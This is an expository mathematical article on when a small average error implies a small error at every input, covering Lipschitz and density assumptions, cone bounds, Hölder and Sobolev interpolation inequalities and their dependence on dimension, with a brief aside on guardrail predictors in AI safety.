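# When Smoothness and Input Density Turn a Small Average Error into a Small Error at Every Input

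## Average error, pointwise error and the gap between them

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a patient's record or a written question, and returns an answer, such as an expected fall in blood pressure or a probability. Developers usually judge a predictor by its average error, the average distance between its answers and the correct ones, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in some population. A predictor can have a very small average error and still be badly wrong on a few rare inputs, because those inputs contribute little to the average.

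A small average error guarantees a small error at every input if two conditions hold: the error cannot change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and every region of inputs has enough probability. A large error at one input then means large errors at nearby inputs, which are common enough to raise the average. How useful this guarantee is in practice depends on how abruptly the error can change, how little probability the least likely region has, and how many dimensions the inputs have.

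### The error measures

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the domain, meaning the set of all inputs under consideration, and let $P$ be the input distribution, which fixes how probable each part of the domain is. The target function $f^*$ gives the correct answer at every input, and $\hat f$ is the predictor that should match it. Their difference is the error function

$$g(x) = \hat f(x) - f^*(x).$$

The pointwise error at an input $x$ is $|g(x)|$. The average error, which statisticians call the L2 error, is the square root of the mean of $g$ squared over the input distribution:

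$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[g(x)^2\right]}.$$

The sup-norm error is the largest pointwise error in the domain:

$$M = \sup_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |g(x)|.$$

("Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no pointwise error exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever some input attains it.)

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so $\varepsilon \le M$. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, notes that $M$ bounds the average of every higher power of the error in the same way, which makes convergence in the sup norm the stronger result. Bounding $M$ in terms of $\varepsilon$ is harder.

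A small $\varepsilon$ limits how common large errors are. By Chebyshev's inequality, the inputs whose pointwise error is at least $t$ have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon^2/t^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, errors of 0.5 or more occur with probability at most 0.04%. The inequality does not restrict where in the input space these errors occur.

### What training controls

Training minimizes a loss, which penalizes each wrong answer. For the two most common losses, the link to average error is exact or nearly exact.

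Start with squared loss. Observed answers are usually noisy: two patients with the same record respond differently to the same drug. Let $Y$ be the observed answer and let the target $f^*(x)$ be the mean of $Y$ at input $x$. Since $Y - \hat f(X)$ equals $(Y - f^*(X)) - g(X)$, squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f^*(X))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[g(X)^2\right].$$

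The cross term is zero because the noise $Y - f^*(x)$ averages to zero at every fixed $x$. The first term on the right comes only from the noise, which no predictor can remove, so it is the lowest possible expected loss. The remaining term is the excess loss, which equals $\varepsilon^2$.

Classifiers and language models usually train on log loss. Here the predictor returns a probability $q(y \mid x)$ for each possible answer $y$, and the penalty is $-\log q(y \mid x)$ for the answer that in fact occurs. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the true probabilities. Subtracting the expected loss of $p$ from that of $q$ leaves

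$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the predicted distribution to the true one. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the true distribution has the lowest loss. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) therefore treats prediction under log loss and estimation under KL divergence as the same problem. In *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*, Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021) use this average over inputs as the risk to minimize.

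KL divergence is an awkward unit for a user, who would rather know how far off a stated probability can be. Pinsker's inequality makes the translation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, and its square is at most half the KL divergence, with natural logarithms. Averaging both sides over inputs gives

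$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\mathrm{TV}(p, q)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{excess loss}.$$

For a yes-or-no question, the total variation distance is $|g(x)|$, the gap between the predicted and true probabilities of "yes", so $\varepsilon^2$ is at most half the excess log loss. If the excess log loss is 0.0002, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01.

All of this concerns expected loss over the whole population, so it applies to a model with low training loss only if that low loss generalizes to the population.

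For both losses, the overall excess is the average of the excess at each input. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) explicitly defines the excess at a fixed input and relates it to the overall excess. At input $x$, it is $g(x)^2$ under squared loss and the KL divergence at $x$ under log loss. A user with one question would want to know the excess at that input, but training reduces the average, which can fall while the excess at some inputs stays large.

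### A spike that the average misses

Take the domain $[0,1]$ with uniformly distributed inputs. Suppose the predictor is exact everywhere except close to $x = 0.5$, where the error climbs in a straight line to 1 and falls back to 0 in the same way. The graph of $g$ is then a triangle of height 1, and $w$ is its half-width. Its squared average error is

$$\varepsilon^2 = 2\int_0^w \left(1 - \frac{t}{w}\right)^2 dt = \frac{2w}{3}.$$

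With $w = 0.000001$ this gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.0008$, while $M = 1$. If the answers are probabilities, the error at $x = 0.5$ is the largest possible, because the predictor returns 1 when the correct answer is 0, or 0 when the correct answer is 1.

Removing the spike would lower the expected squared loss by less than 0.000001, so the training signal to remove it is tiny. Testing is also unlikely to find it, because it covers only two millionths of the domain. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 2% chance of including any point inside the spike.

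A smaller average error does not by itself guarantee a smaller sup-norm error. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any $H \geq 2\varepsilon$, a triangle of height $H$ and half-width $w = 3\varepsilon^2/(2H^2)$ has average error $\varepsilon$ and sup-norm error $H$, so $\varepsilon$ alone gives no useful bound on $M$. Averaging a higher power of the error gives the spike more weight (for the tenth power, the tenth root of the average is about 0.21), but an estimate of that average from random inputs still misses the spike unless at least one input lands on it.

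Trained networks show the same gap between average and pointwise error, though less tidily. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, fitted a small network to 1,000 noisy samples of the Doppler function, a standard test curve that oscillates rapidly near 0 and slowly further to the right. The fit was accurate over most of the interval, but the network smoothed away the oscillations near 0, and most of its error occurred below $x = 0.2$. They point out that the usual guarantees for networks trained on a whole dataset bound the integrated squared error but do not bound the error at a particular rough input. In an experiment in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022), the average absolute error was 0.0028 and the largest error was 0.19.

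### Who needs the error to be small everywhere

Someone whose inputs arrive at random from $P$, and for whom all mistakes are about equally bad, can accept an average error of $\varepsilon$. But a small average error doesn't help a patient whose own prediction is wrong. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure, using a method that is right for 95% of patients. The method could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% overall if it is right for more than 95% of older patients.

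A test of 10,000 inputs would probably miss the spike above, but if a million users each send one random input, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of them hits it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this mismatch for language models, which often receive orders of magnitude more queries in deployment than in an evaluation. Sometimes $P$ is also the wrong distribution. Berner and colleagues list uses for which average accuracy is not enough, including face-recognition logins, where an attacker can pick the input, and any setting where the inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

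The same difficulty arises in some work on AI safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements. Such a system could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an action is to cause harm before it is taken. The proposal requires a training objective that reaches zero only when the system agrees with the Bayesian posterior (the probability that follows from a prior and the data) on every query.

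That is a pointwise demand, but it applies only when the training objective is exactly zero, and real training stops at some small positive value. If the objective were a weighted average of squared errors, a query with a weight of one in a billion could be answered with probability 1 when the correct value is 0, and this would add only a billionth to the total. Bengio and colleagues allow for such errors. They assume only that disagreement with the posterior becomes rare among the queries that arise in deployment, and they warn that after finite training the system may still be overconfident on a few rare ones. Their safety theorem does not rule out these errors, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones and does not cover uncoordinated mistakes.

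Better statistical methods do not solve this problem unless they assume something about the world. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about prediction intervals. If a method guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability by itself. Without a smoothness assumption, finite data cannot rule out a sudden jump at that exact input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still lists this result among the basic limits of the field.

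Wider intervals can guarantee coverage within groups. To be sure of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, a doctor can use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall, and Barber and colleagues prove that no assumption-free method does substantially better. By the same arithmetic, the mean squared error in a group with probability $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/\delta$, a bound that grows without limit as the group shrinks towards a single input.

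### Smoothness and density

The spike suggests what to assume. It does its damage by rising to 1 and returning to 0 within a tiny distance, and a limit on steepness forbids that. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that the function can change per unit of distance between inputs. For the error function it is

$$L = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|g(x) - g(x')|}{\|x - x'\|},$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Because $g$ is a difference, $L$ is at most the predictor's own Lipschitz constant plus the target's. A smooth predictor is therefore not sufficient if the truth itself jumps about.

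The spike satisfies a Lipschitz condition with $L = 1/w$, which is one million. The Doppler function also satisfies one, with $L$ equal to its steepest slope, about 190. The condition is useful only if $L$ is known and small.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee that a small average error means a small error at every input. Suppose the domain is still $[0,1]$, but every input drawn from $P$ falls in the left half. Let $g$ be zero there and rise in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0.5$ to 1 at $x = 1$. The slope of this error function never exceeds $L = 2$, and its average is zero because $P$ gives the right half no probability, yet $M = 1$.

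*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the design that Bengio and colleagues develop, discusses the related case of a query that conditions on an event of probability zero. A conditional probability is a ratio, and in this case its numerator and denominator are both zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. The paper raises the concern that a hidden process could exploit this freedom to steer events.

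A lower bound on the density rules such regions out. The density $p_X(x)$ measures how much probability the input distribution has per unit of volume near $x$. The density lower bound is a number $c > 0$ with

$$p_X(x) \ge c \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

so that any region of volume $V$ has probability at least $cV$. On the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, $c$ can be at most 1, and only the uniform distribution reaches that value. Imaizumi makes this assumption on the unit cube and calls it important for estimating the target over the entire domain.

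As with $L$, the size of $c$ matters. If the right half of the interval has density 0.0001 instead of zero, the straight-line error above has $\varepsilon \approx 0.004$ and $M$ is still 1.

The Lipschitz bound thus excludes narrow spikes, and the density bound excludes regions that carry little or no weight in the average. The spike example breaks only the Lipschitz bound, since its input density is uniform with $c = 1$. The straight-line example breaks only the density bound, since its error has a Lipschitz constant of 2. When both conditions hold, $\varepsilon$, $L$, $c$ and the dimension $d$ determine an upper bound on $M$.

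These conditions are hard to check for an actual network. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) derives a uniform error bound from a similar pair of assumptions, Lipschitz continuity and a limit on how far any point can lie from the nearest sample, but does not claim that trained networks satisfy them. The required Lipschitz constants of the network's gradient are rarely available in closed form, and certifying that the samples cover the domain takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions.

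## How a Lipschitz bound controls the error at every point

Suppose the error function $g$ reaches its largest size, $M$, at an input $x_0$. Over a distance $t$ it can change by at most $Lt$, so its size at any other input satisfies

$$|g(x)| \ge M - L\,\|x - x_0\|.$$

The graph of the right-hand side is a cone with its tip at height $M$ above $x_0$, and it reaches zero at distance $M/L$ from $x_0$. For example, if $M = 0.5$ and $L = 10$, the error is at least 0.25 at every input within 0.025 of $x_0$.

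### The cone under the error function

Assume for now that the ball of radius $M/L$ around $x_0$ lies entirely inside the domain. Ignoring every input outside the ball can only lower the average, and so can replacing the density inside it by $c$. Hence

$$\varepsilon^2 \;\ge\; c \int_{\|x-x_0\| \le M/L} \left(M - L\|x-x_0\|\right)^2 dx.$$

The integrand depends only on the distance $t$ from $x_0$, so the integral splits into thin spherical shells. Write $v_d$ for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, which is 2 for $d=1$, $\pi$ for $d=2$ and $4\pi/3$ for $d=3$. A ball of radius $t$ has volume $v_d t^d$, so a shell of thickness $dt$ has volume $d\,v_d\,t^{d-1}dt$. The substitution $t = (M/L)u$ then gives

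$$\varepsilon^2 \;\ge\; c\,d\,v_d\,M^2\left(\frac{M}{L}\right)^{d}\int_0^1 (1-u)^2u^{d-1}\,du.$$

Expanding the square, the last integral is $\frac1d - \frac{2}{d+1} + \frac{1}{d+2}$, which equals $\frac{2}{d(d+1)(d+2)}$. Solving for $M$ gives the basic result:

$$M^{d+2} \;\le\; \frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{2\,c\,v_d}\;L^d\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Analysts call a bound of this type an interpolation inequality, because it limits one norm of a function by a product of powers of a weaker norm and a stronger one. In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) use the same cone to prove the bound for data on a curved surface inside the input space. Their constant is twice as large because they allow for curvature that shrinks volumes by up to half.

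Taking the root, $M$ is at most a constant times $L^{d/(d+2)}\varepsilon^{2/(d+2)}$. These powers come from a trade-off that the integral hides. *Long Time Behavior of First Order Mean Field Games on Euclidean Space* (2018), a paper on games with very many players, makes the trade-off visible by averaging the error over a neighbourhood and then choosing the neighbourhood's size. With a ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$, the argument gives

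$$M \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{c\,v_d\,r^d}} + L\,r.$$

The ball has probability at least $c\,v_d r^d$, so the root-mean-square error inside it is at most the first term. The second term is the most by which the error at $x_0$ can exceed the error elsewhere in the ball. The first term grows as the ball shrinks, because large errors in a region of low probability add little to $\varepsilon$, and the second grows with the radius, because the error can fall further between $x_0$ and the edge. The best radius is proportional to $(\varepsilon/L)^{2/(d+2)}$, and multiplying it by $L$ gives the same powers of $\varepsilon$ and $L$ as the cone.

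### Why the exponent cannot improve

The cone is a possible error function, so the same assumptions cannot give a smaller bound. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit cube, so that $c = 1$, and $g$ is a cone of slope $L$ and height $M$ above the centre of the cube, and zero outside the ball of radius $M/L$. If $M \le L/2$, the ball fits inside the cube and every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality. The triangular spike from earlier is this cone in one dimension, and the formula gives its exact height, $M = 1$.

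Shrinking the cone settles the question of the exponent. With $L$ fixed, a cone of height $M$ has an average error proportional to $M^{(d+2)/2}$. If some bound of the form $M \le C\varepsilon^{\theta}$ held with $\theta$ above $2/(d+2)$, then a cone of small enough height would violate it, whatever the constant $C$. *Long Time Behavior of First Order Mean Field Games on Euclidean Space* gives the one-dimensional case: triangles of slope 1 and height $1/k$, whose L2 norm is $k^{-3/2}/\sqrt3$. (As printed, the triangle jumps at 0 and so is not Lipschitz on the whole line. The example works on the half-line that starts at 0.)

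A stronger assumption, such as a bound on second derivatives, could guarantee a smaller error because it would rule out the cone's sharp tip and rim.

### Corners and edges

The derivation relies on the whole ball lying inside the domain, but the largest error may occur at the boundary, where part of the ball falls outside and contributes nothing to the average. On the unit cube, the worst place is a corner, where each coordinate can move in only one of its two directions. A ball of radius up to 1 centered there therefore has only a fraction $2^{-d}$ of its volume inside the cube.

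No other point of the cube keeps a smaller share. Consider one coordinate at a time. Along any line in that direction the ball covers an interval centred on $x_0$'s coordinate, with a half-length of at most 1. Cutting this interval down to $[0,1]$ removes at most half of it. After $d$ such cuts at least $2^{-d}$ of the ball remains. The same holds for every smaller ball with the same centre, so the integral of the squared cone also keeps at least a $2^{-d}$ share. For every point of the cube, then, as long as $M \le L$,

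$$M^{d+2} \;\le\; 2^d\,\frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{2\,c\,v_d}\;L^d\,\varepsilon^2.$$

When we take the root, the bound on $M$ rises by a factor of $2^{d/(d+2)}$. This factor is 1.26 in one dimension and 1.78 in ten, and stays below 2 in every dimension. The earlier straight-line error, in the version with density 0.0001 on the right half of the interval, also attains this bound, because the corner formula gives exactly $M = 1$.

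Nakano (2026), in *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains*, proves a version for boxes with any side lengths, including their corners. The equations in the title come from control theory. A network is trained to solve one of them using its average squared residual, which measures how badly it fails to satisfy the equation at random points, but the theory of these equations requires a small residual at every point. Nakano's proof is rougher than the cone integral. It uses only the ball of radius $M/(2L)$, where the error is at least $M/2$, and treats the error there as exactly $M/2$. This changes the constant but not the exponent.

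His version also covers error functions so flat that the cone does not reach zero inside the box. In that case $M$ is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, and the dimension affects only the constant.

### What the bound demands as dimension grows

Solving the formula for the average error gives the value a developer must reach to guarantee a chosen $M$. The table lists these values for $M = 0.1$, with $L = 1$ and $c = 1$. The interior column applies if the point with the largest error is at least 0.1 from the boundary, and the corner column applies wherever that point is in the cube.

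| Dimension $d$ | $\varepsilon$ needed, interior point | $\varepsilon$ needed, corner | Factor by which $\varepsilon$ must fall to halve $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.0072 | 0.0036 | 4 |
| 10 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $6\times10^{-9}$ | 64 |
| 30 | $2\times10^{-20}$ | $6\times10^{-25}$ | 65,536 |
| 3,072 | $10^{-3273}$ | $10^{-3736}$ | $10^{463}$ |

These targets are ordinary in one or two dimensions. In ten dimensions, the excess squared loss must be about $4\times10^{-14}$, even for an interior point. The dimension in the last row is the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and the required $\varepsilon$ there is far too small to store as a standard floating-point number.

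A ball of fixed radius contains a much smaller share of the inputs in high dimensions. With $M = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the base of the cone is a ball of radius 0.1. In two dimensions, about 3% of uniform inputs land that close to a given interior point, but in ten dimensions only one in four billion does. A large error confined to such a ball barely raises the average, even though the error function is not steep.

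For a given $\varepsilon$, moving from the interior to a corner less than doubles the bound on $M$. But as the corner column shows, it lowers the $\varepsilon$ required for a given $M$ by a factor of $2^{d/2}$, which is 32 in ten dimensions and about 33,000 in thirty.

Halving the bound by making the error function flatter requires dividing its Lipschitz constant $L$ by 8 in one dimension, 4 in two, 2.3 in ten and barely more than 2 in 3,072.

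### The high-dimensional limit

For large $d$, Stirling's approximation for factorials gives $v_d^{1/d} \approx \sqrt{2\pi e/d}$. The factor $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ is negligible after taking a root of order $d+2$, and for any average error that a developer could reach, $\varepsilon^{2/(d+2)}$ is close to 1. With $c=1$ this leaves

$$M \;\lesssim\; L\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\pi e}} \;\approx\; 0.24\,L\sqrt d.$$

The square root is approximately the radius of a ball of volume 1, which is about 13.4 in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the domain is such a ball, with uniform inputs, $L = 1$, and the largest error at the centre. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 divides the excess squared loss by a million but lowers the bound on $M$ only from 13.42 to 13.36.

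A ball of radius 13 does not fit inside a unit cube, so the formula does not apply there at these error levels. A simpler argument does. For a random input $X$, the error at $x_0$ is at most $|g(X)| + L\|X - x_0\|$. Averaging over $X$ gives

$$M \;\le\; \varepsilon + L\;\mathbb{E}\,\|X - x_0\|.$$

This applies the neighbourhood argument to the entire domain. On the cube, the mean distance from $x_0$ is largest when $x_0$ is a corner, at about $\sqrt{d/3}$, or 32 for $d = 3{,}072$. So with $L = 1$ the bound is $\varepsilon + 32$.

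This bound is nearly attained, even though it looks very loose. Almost all inputs lie at a distance between 31 and 33 from the corner, because the distance has a standard deviation of only 0.26. An error shaped like a cone, with slope 1 and height 31 at the corner, is therefore nonzero at only about one input in 20,000, and all of those inputs are near the cone's rim, where the error is small. The average error is about 0.0006, while the error at the corner is 31.

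Even a much smaller $L$ allows a large error at a corner. The diagonal of the cube is about 55, so with $L = 1$ the error can change by about 55 between opposite corners, which may be too generous. Suppose instead that it can change by at most 1 across the entire cube, so $L = 1/55$. Scaling the same cone down gives an average error of about 0.00001 and an error of 0.56 at the corner. If the answers are probabilities, an error of 0.56 can turn a correct 20% into a reported 76%.

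In high dimensions, the guarantee depends almost entirely on $L$. To guarantee $M \le 0.1$ on this cube from an average error of 0.01, the averaged bound requires $L$ to be at most about 0.0028. With that limit, the error changes by less than 0.16 between an all-black image and an all-white one, so it is close to constant over the domain. This guarantee does not depend on the density bound $c$, and reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0 would raise the limit on $L$ only to 0.0031.

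A different kind of average can replace the Lipschitz condition, but the resulting bound still weakens as the dimension $d$ grows. Imaizumi takes the largest squared error within a distance $h$ of each input and averages that over inputs. A large error at one point then enters the average at every input within $h$ of it, however narrow the spike, so the average is at least a constant times $h^d M^2$, where $M$ is the largest error. On the unit cube, with uniform inputs and distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the error at a corner can still be 100,000 times the square root of this average when $h = 0.1$ and $d = 10$.

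### The worst case and a given predictor

These bounds hold for every error function with the stated $L$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$. The function that attains them is unusual, because it is zero over most of the domain and rises to a single peak at the maximum slope in every direction. The largest error of a particular trained predictor may be much smaller than the bounds allow, and for some estimation methods direct analysis gives a better bound.

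Nakano trained small networks on an equation with a known solution, so we can compare the bound with the measured error. The equation has one time and one space coordinate, and the domain is a rectangle of area 6. With uniform inputs, $d = 2$ and $c = 1/6$. One network, 64 units wide, had a root-mean-square error of 0.0015 and a largest error of 0.0125 on a grid of 5,151 points. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 12.2, the product of its layer norms, and the steepest slope of the true solution is about 1.4, so $L$ is at most 13.6. With these values the cone formula allows an error of up to 0.26 in the interior and 0.37 at a corner, 20 to 30 times the largest error on the grid.

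Much of the gap probably comes from the estimate of $L$. A product of layer norms is an upper limit that can far exceed the true constant. Adding the solution's slope inflates the estimate further, because a good fit has nearly the same slopes as its target, and these largely cancel in $g$. If the error function's true constant were 0.1, the interior bound would be 0.023, less than twice the measured maximum. But nobody has established that constant, and measuring the error on a grid cannot replace it, because some points of the rectangle lie 0.03 from the nearest grid point, and a function with slope 13.6 can rise by 0.4 over that distance.

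The actual maximum error can rise even when the average error falls. Nakano also solved the equation with a kernel method, which builds the solution from identical bumps centred on a grid. When he refined the grid from 25 to 49 points in space, the root-mean-square error on the central part of the domain fell from 0.0015 to 0.0008, while the largest error there rose from 0.0039 to 0.0050. The cone bound allows this because it only limits how large the maximum can be at each level of average error.

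The derivation can give tighter bounds at individual inputs. It does not depend on $x_0$ being the worst input, so the same inequality holds at any input with $|g(x_0)|$ in place of $M$. It also requires the limit on slope only within the ball under the cone, so an input in a flat region gets a smaller bound than the global $L$ implies.

A function's largest slope can be far greater than its average slope. Finlay and colleagues measured how steeply an image classifier's output changes at each test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images with 3,072 values each. The mean gradient norm was 0.37 and the largest was 13.70. However, these are slopes of the predictor, and the bound requires slopes of the error function. They were also measured only at the test images, while the cone requires a limit on the slope throughout the surrounding ball. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest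 gradient found on a dataset can grossly underestimate the true Lipschitz constant, because the function may be steepest between the data points.

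## What stronger smoothness adds

Limits on higher derivatives rule out the cone's sharp tip. A peak of the same height must then be wider at the top, so it raises the average error more.

### Hölder bounds

A Hölder condition of order $s$ generalizes the Lipschitz condition. For $s$ between 0 and 1 it requires $|g(x)-g(x')| \le A\,\|x-x'\|^s$, which is the Lipschitz condition when $s=1$. For larger $s$, write $s = r+t$ with $r$ a whole number and $0<t\le1$. The condition then requires every derivative of order $r$ to satisfy the inequality with exponent $t$. Order 2, for example, means that the slopes of $g$ are themselves Lipschitz. The Hölder norm is the smallest $A$ that also bounds the size of $g$ and of all its derivatives up to order $r$. On the unit cube with density at least $c$,

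$$M \;\le\; C\,A^{\frac{d}{2s+d}}\;\varepsilon^{\frac{2s}{2s+d}},$$

where $C$ depends on $s$, $d$ and $c$. With $s=1$ the exponents are $d/(d+2)$ and $2/(d+2)$, as in the Lipschitz case.

The proof extends the neighbourhood argument. Within a distance $\rho$ of the worst input $x_0$, the error function differs from a polynomial of degree $r$ (its Taylor polynomial at $x_0$) by at most a constant times $A\rho^s$. The value of such a polynomial at $x_0$ is at most a constant times its root-mean-square size over the neighbourhood, and that constant does not depend on $\rho$. Hence

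$$M \;\le\; C'\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{c\,\rho^d}} + A\rho^s\right).$$

The two terms balance when $\rho = (\varepsilon/A)^{2/(2s+d)}$, up to a constant, and substituting this radius gives the bound. Near an edge, a small cube inside the domain replaces the ball.

The exponent is the best possible, for the same reason as before. Shrinking a smooth bump to width $w$ and scaling its height to $w^s$ keeps its derivatives of order $s$ at the same size. The bump's average error $\varepsilon$ is then proportional to $w^{s+d/2}$, so its height is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2s/(2s+d)}$.

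For orders up to 1, one version of the bound requires less information than the average error. *Interpolation between Hölder and Lebesgue spaces with applications* (Molchanova, Roskovec and Soudský, 2018) uses only the volume of the region where a function exceeds half its value at a given point. In two dimensions, with uniform inputs and $L=1$, an error of 0.1 at an interior point means that errors exceed 0.05 throughout a disc of radius 0.05. So if errors above 0.05 have a probability below 0.78%, no interior error reaches 0.1. In ten dimensions, the same conclusion requires a probability below $2.49\times10^{-13}$.

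### Sobolev bounds

A Hölder condition limits derivatives at every input. A Sobolev condition limits only their mean square, so it allows large derivatives in small regions.

The proof uses the Fourier transform $\hat g(\xi)$, which describes $g$ as a sum of waves. The length of $\xi$ is a wave's frequency, and $\hat g(\xi)$ is its weight. Suppose for now that $g$ is defined on all of $d$-dimensional space, and write

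$$\|g\|^2 = \int |\hat g(\xi)|^2\,d\xi, \qquad S^2 = \int |\xi|^{2s}\,|\hat g(\xi)|^2\,d\xi.$$

The first quantity equals the integral of $g^2$, so $\|g\| \le \varepsilon/\sqrt c$ if $g$ is zero outside the domain. For whole $s$, the second is the integral of the squared derivatives of order $s$. The claim is that for $s > d/2$,

$$M \;\le\; K\,\|g\|^{1-\frac{d}{2s}}\;S^{\frac{d}{2s}}.$$

No wave exceeds height 1, so $M \le (2\pi)^{-d/2}\int|\hat g(\xi)|\,d\xi$. Split this integral at a frequency $\Lambda$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the low-frequency part by the square root of the volume of a ball of radius $\Lambda$ times $\|g\|$:

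$$\int_{|\xi|\le\Lambda}|\hat g|\,d\xi \;\le\; \sqrt{v_d}\;\Lambda^{d/2}\,\|g\|.$$

For the high frequencies, multiply and divide by $|\xi|^s$ before applying the same inequality:

$$\int_{|\xi|>\Lambda}|\hat g|\,d\xi \;\le\; \left(\int_{|\xi|>\Lambda}|\xi|^{-2s}\,d\xi\right)^{1/2} S \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{d\,v_d}{2s-d}}\;\Lambda^{d/2-s}\,S.$$

The last integral is finite only if $2s>d$, which is why the theorem needs $s>d/2$. Choosing $\Lambda = (S/\|g\|)^{1/s}$ makes both parts proportional to $\|g\|^{1-d/(2s)}S^{d/(2s)}$, and

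$$K = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\sqrt{v_d}\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{2s-d}}\right).$$

*Suppression of chemotactic explosion by mixing* (2015), a paper on cells that move along chemical gradients, uses this split for periodic functions. It also applies the split to derivatives, showing that those of order $m$ are also small everywhere if $s$ exceeds $m + d/2$. With $m=1$, a small average error implies that the error function is nearly flat.

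The split makes the constant only slightly larger than necessary. For $d=2$ and $s=2$ it gives $K\approx0.56$, and Schütz, Ziebell and colleagues (2016) prove in *Sharp pointwise estimates for functions in the Sobolev spaces H^s(R^n)* that the best constant is exactly 0.5. They apply Cauchy–Schwarz once, with the weight $1+|\xi|^{2s}$ on all frequencies, and then rescale the input to best balance the two norms.

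Mathematicians usually call both the Hölder and Sobolev versions Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequalities, after Emilio Gagliardo and Louis Nirenberg, who presented the general family independently in 1958. *Sharp estimates for the number of degrees of freedom* also calls the Sobolev version the Agmon inequality.

### Exponents in ten dimensions

| Order $s$ | Hölder exponent of $\varepsilon$ | Fall in $\varepsilon$ that halves the Hölder bound | Sobolev exponent of $\varepsilon$ | Fall in $\varepsilon$ that halves the Sobolev bound |
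|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 64 times | does not apply | does not apply |
| 6 | 0.55 | 3.6 times | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.8 times | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 50 | 0.91 | 2.1 times | 0.90 | 2.2 times |

A Sobolev bound of order $s$ gives the same exponent as a Hölder bound of order $s-d/2$, so limiting derivatives only on average loses $d/2$ orders of smoothness. In ten dimensions, for example, a Sobolev bound of order 6 gives the same exponent as a Lipschitz bound. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the Sobolev version gives a bound only if the order is above 1,536.

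The table leaves out the size of the derivatives, which usually grows with their order. A wave of frequency $\omega$ has derivatives of order $s$ proportional to $\omega^s$, and as $s$ increases, the factor $A^{d/(2s+d)}$ in the Hölder bound approaches $\omega^{d/2}$. The Fourier split gives the limiting case directly. If $g$ contains no waves with more than $\nu$ cycles per unit distance, the high-frequency part is zero and

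$$M \;\le\; \sqrt{v_d}\;\nu^{d/2}\,\|g\|.$$

The exponent is now 1, the best possible, but in ten dimensions the factor grows from 1.6 at $\nu=1$ to about 160,000 at $\nu=10$. So even an infinitely smooth error function can have a largest error far above its average if it oscillates quickly.

### Why a small average gradient is weak evidence

A network's average gradient over a sample of inputs is easy to measure, but it resembles a Sobolev bound of order 1, which controls the largest error only in one dimension.

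With inputs uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube, an error shaped like a cone of height 1 and radius 0.1 has a slope of 10. The cone covers so little of the cube that the root-mean-square gradient is only 0.00016 and the average error is 0.000002, but the largest error is 1. Halving the radius doubles the slope but makes the root-mean-square gradient 16 times smaller.

In two dimensions the cone no longer works as a counterexample, because its mean squared gradient stays the same as it narrows. A more slowly rising function does. On the disc of radius 1, let

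$$g(x) = \log\log\left(1+\frac{1}{|x|}\right),$$

which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. Write $\rho=|x|$ and substitute $t=\log(1+1/\rho)$. The integral of the squared gradient becomes

$$2\pi\int_{\log 2}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{(1+\rho)\,t^2} \;\le\; \frac{2\pi}{\log 2} \;\approx\; 9.1.$$

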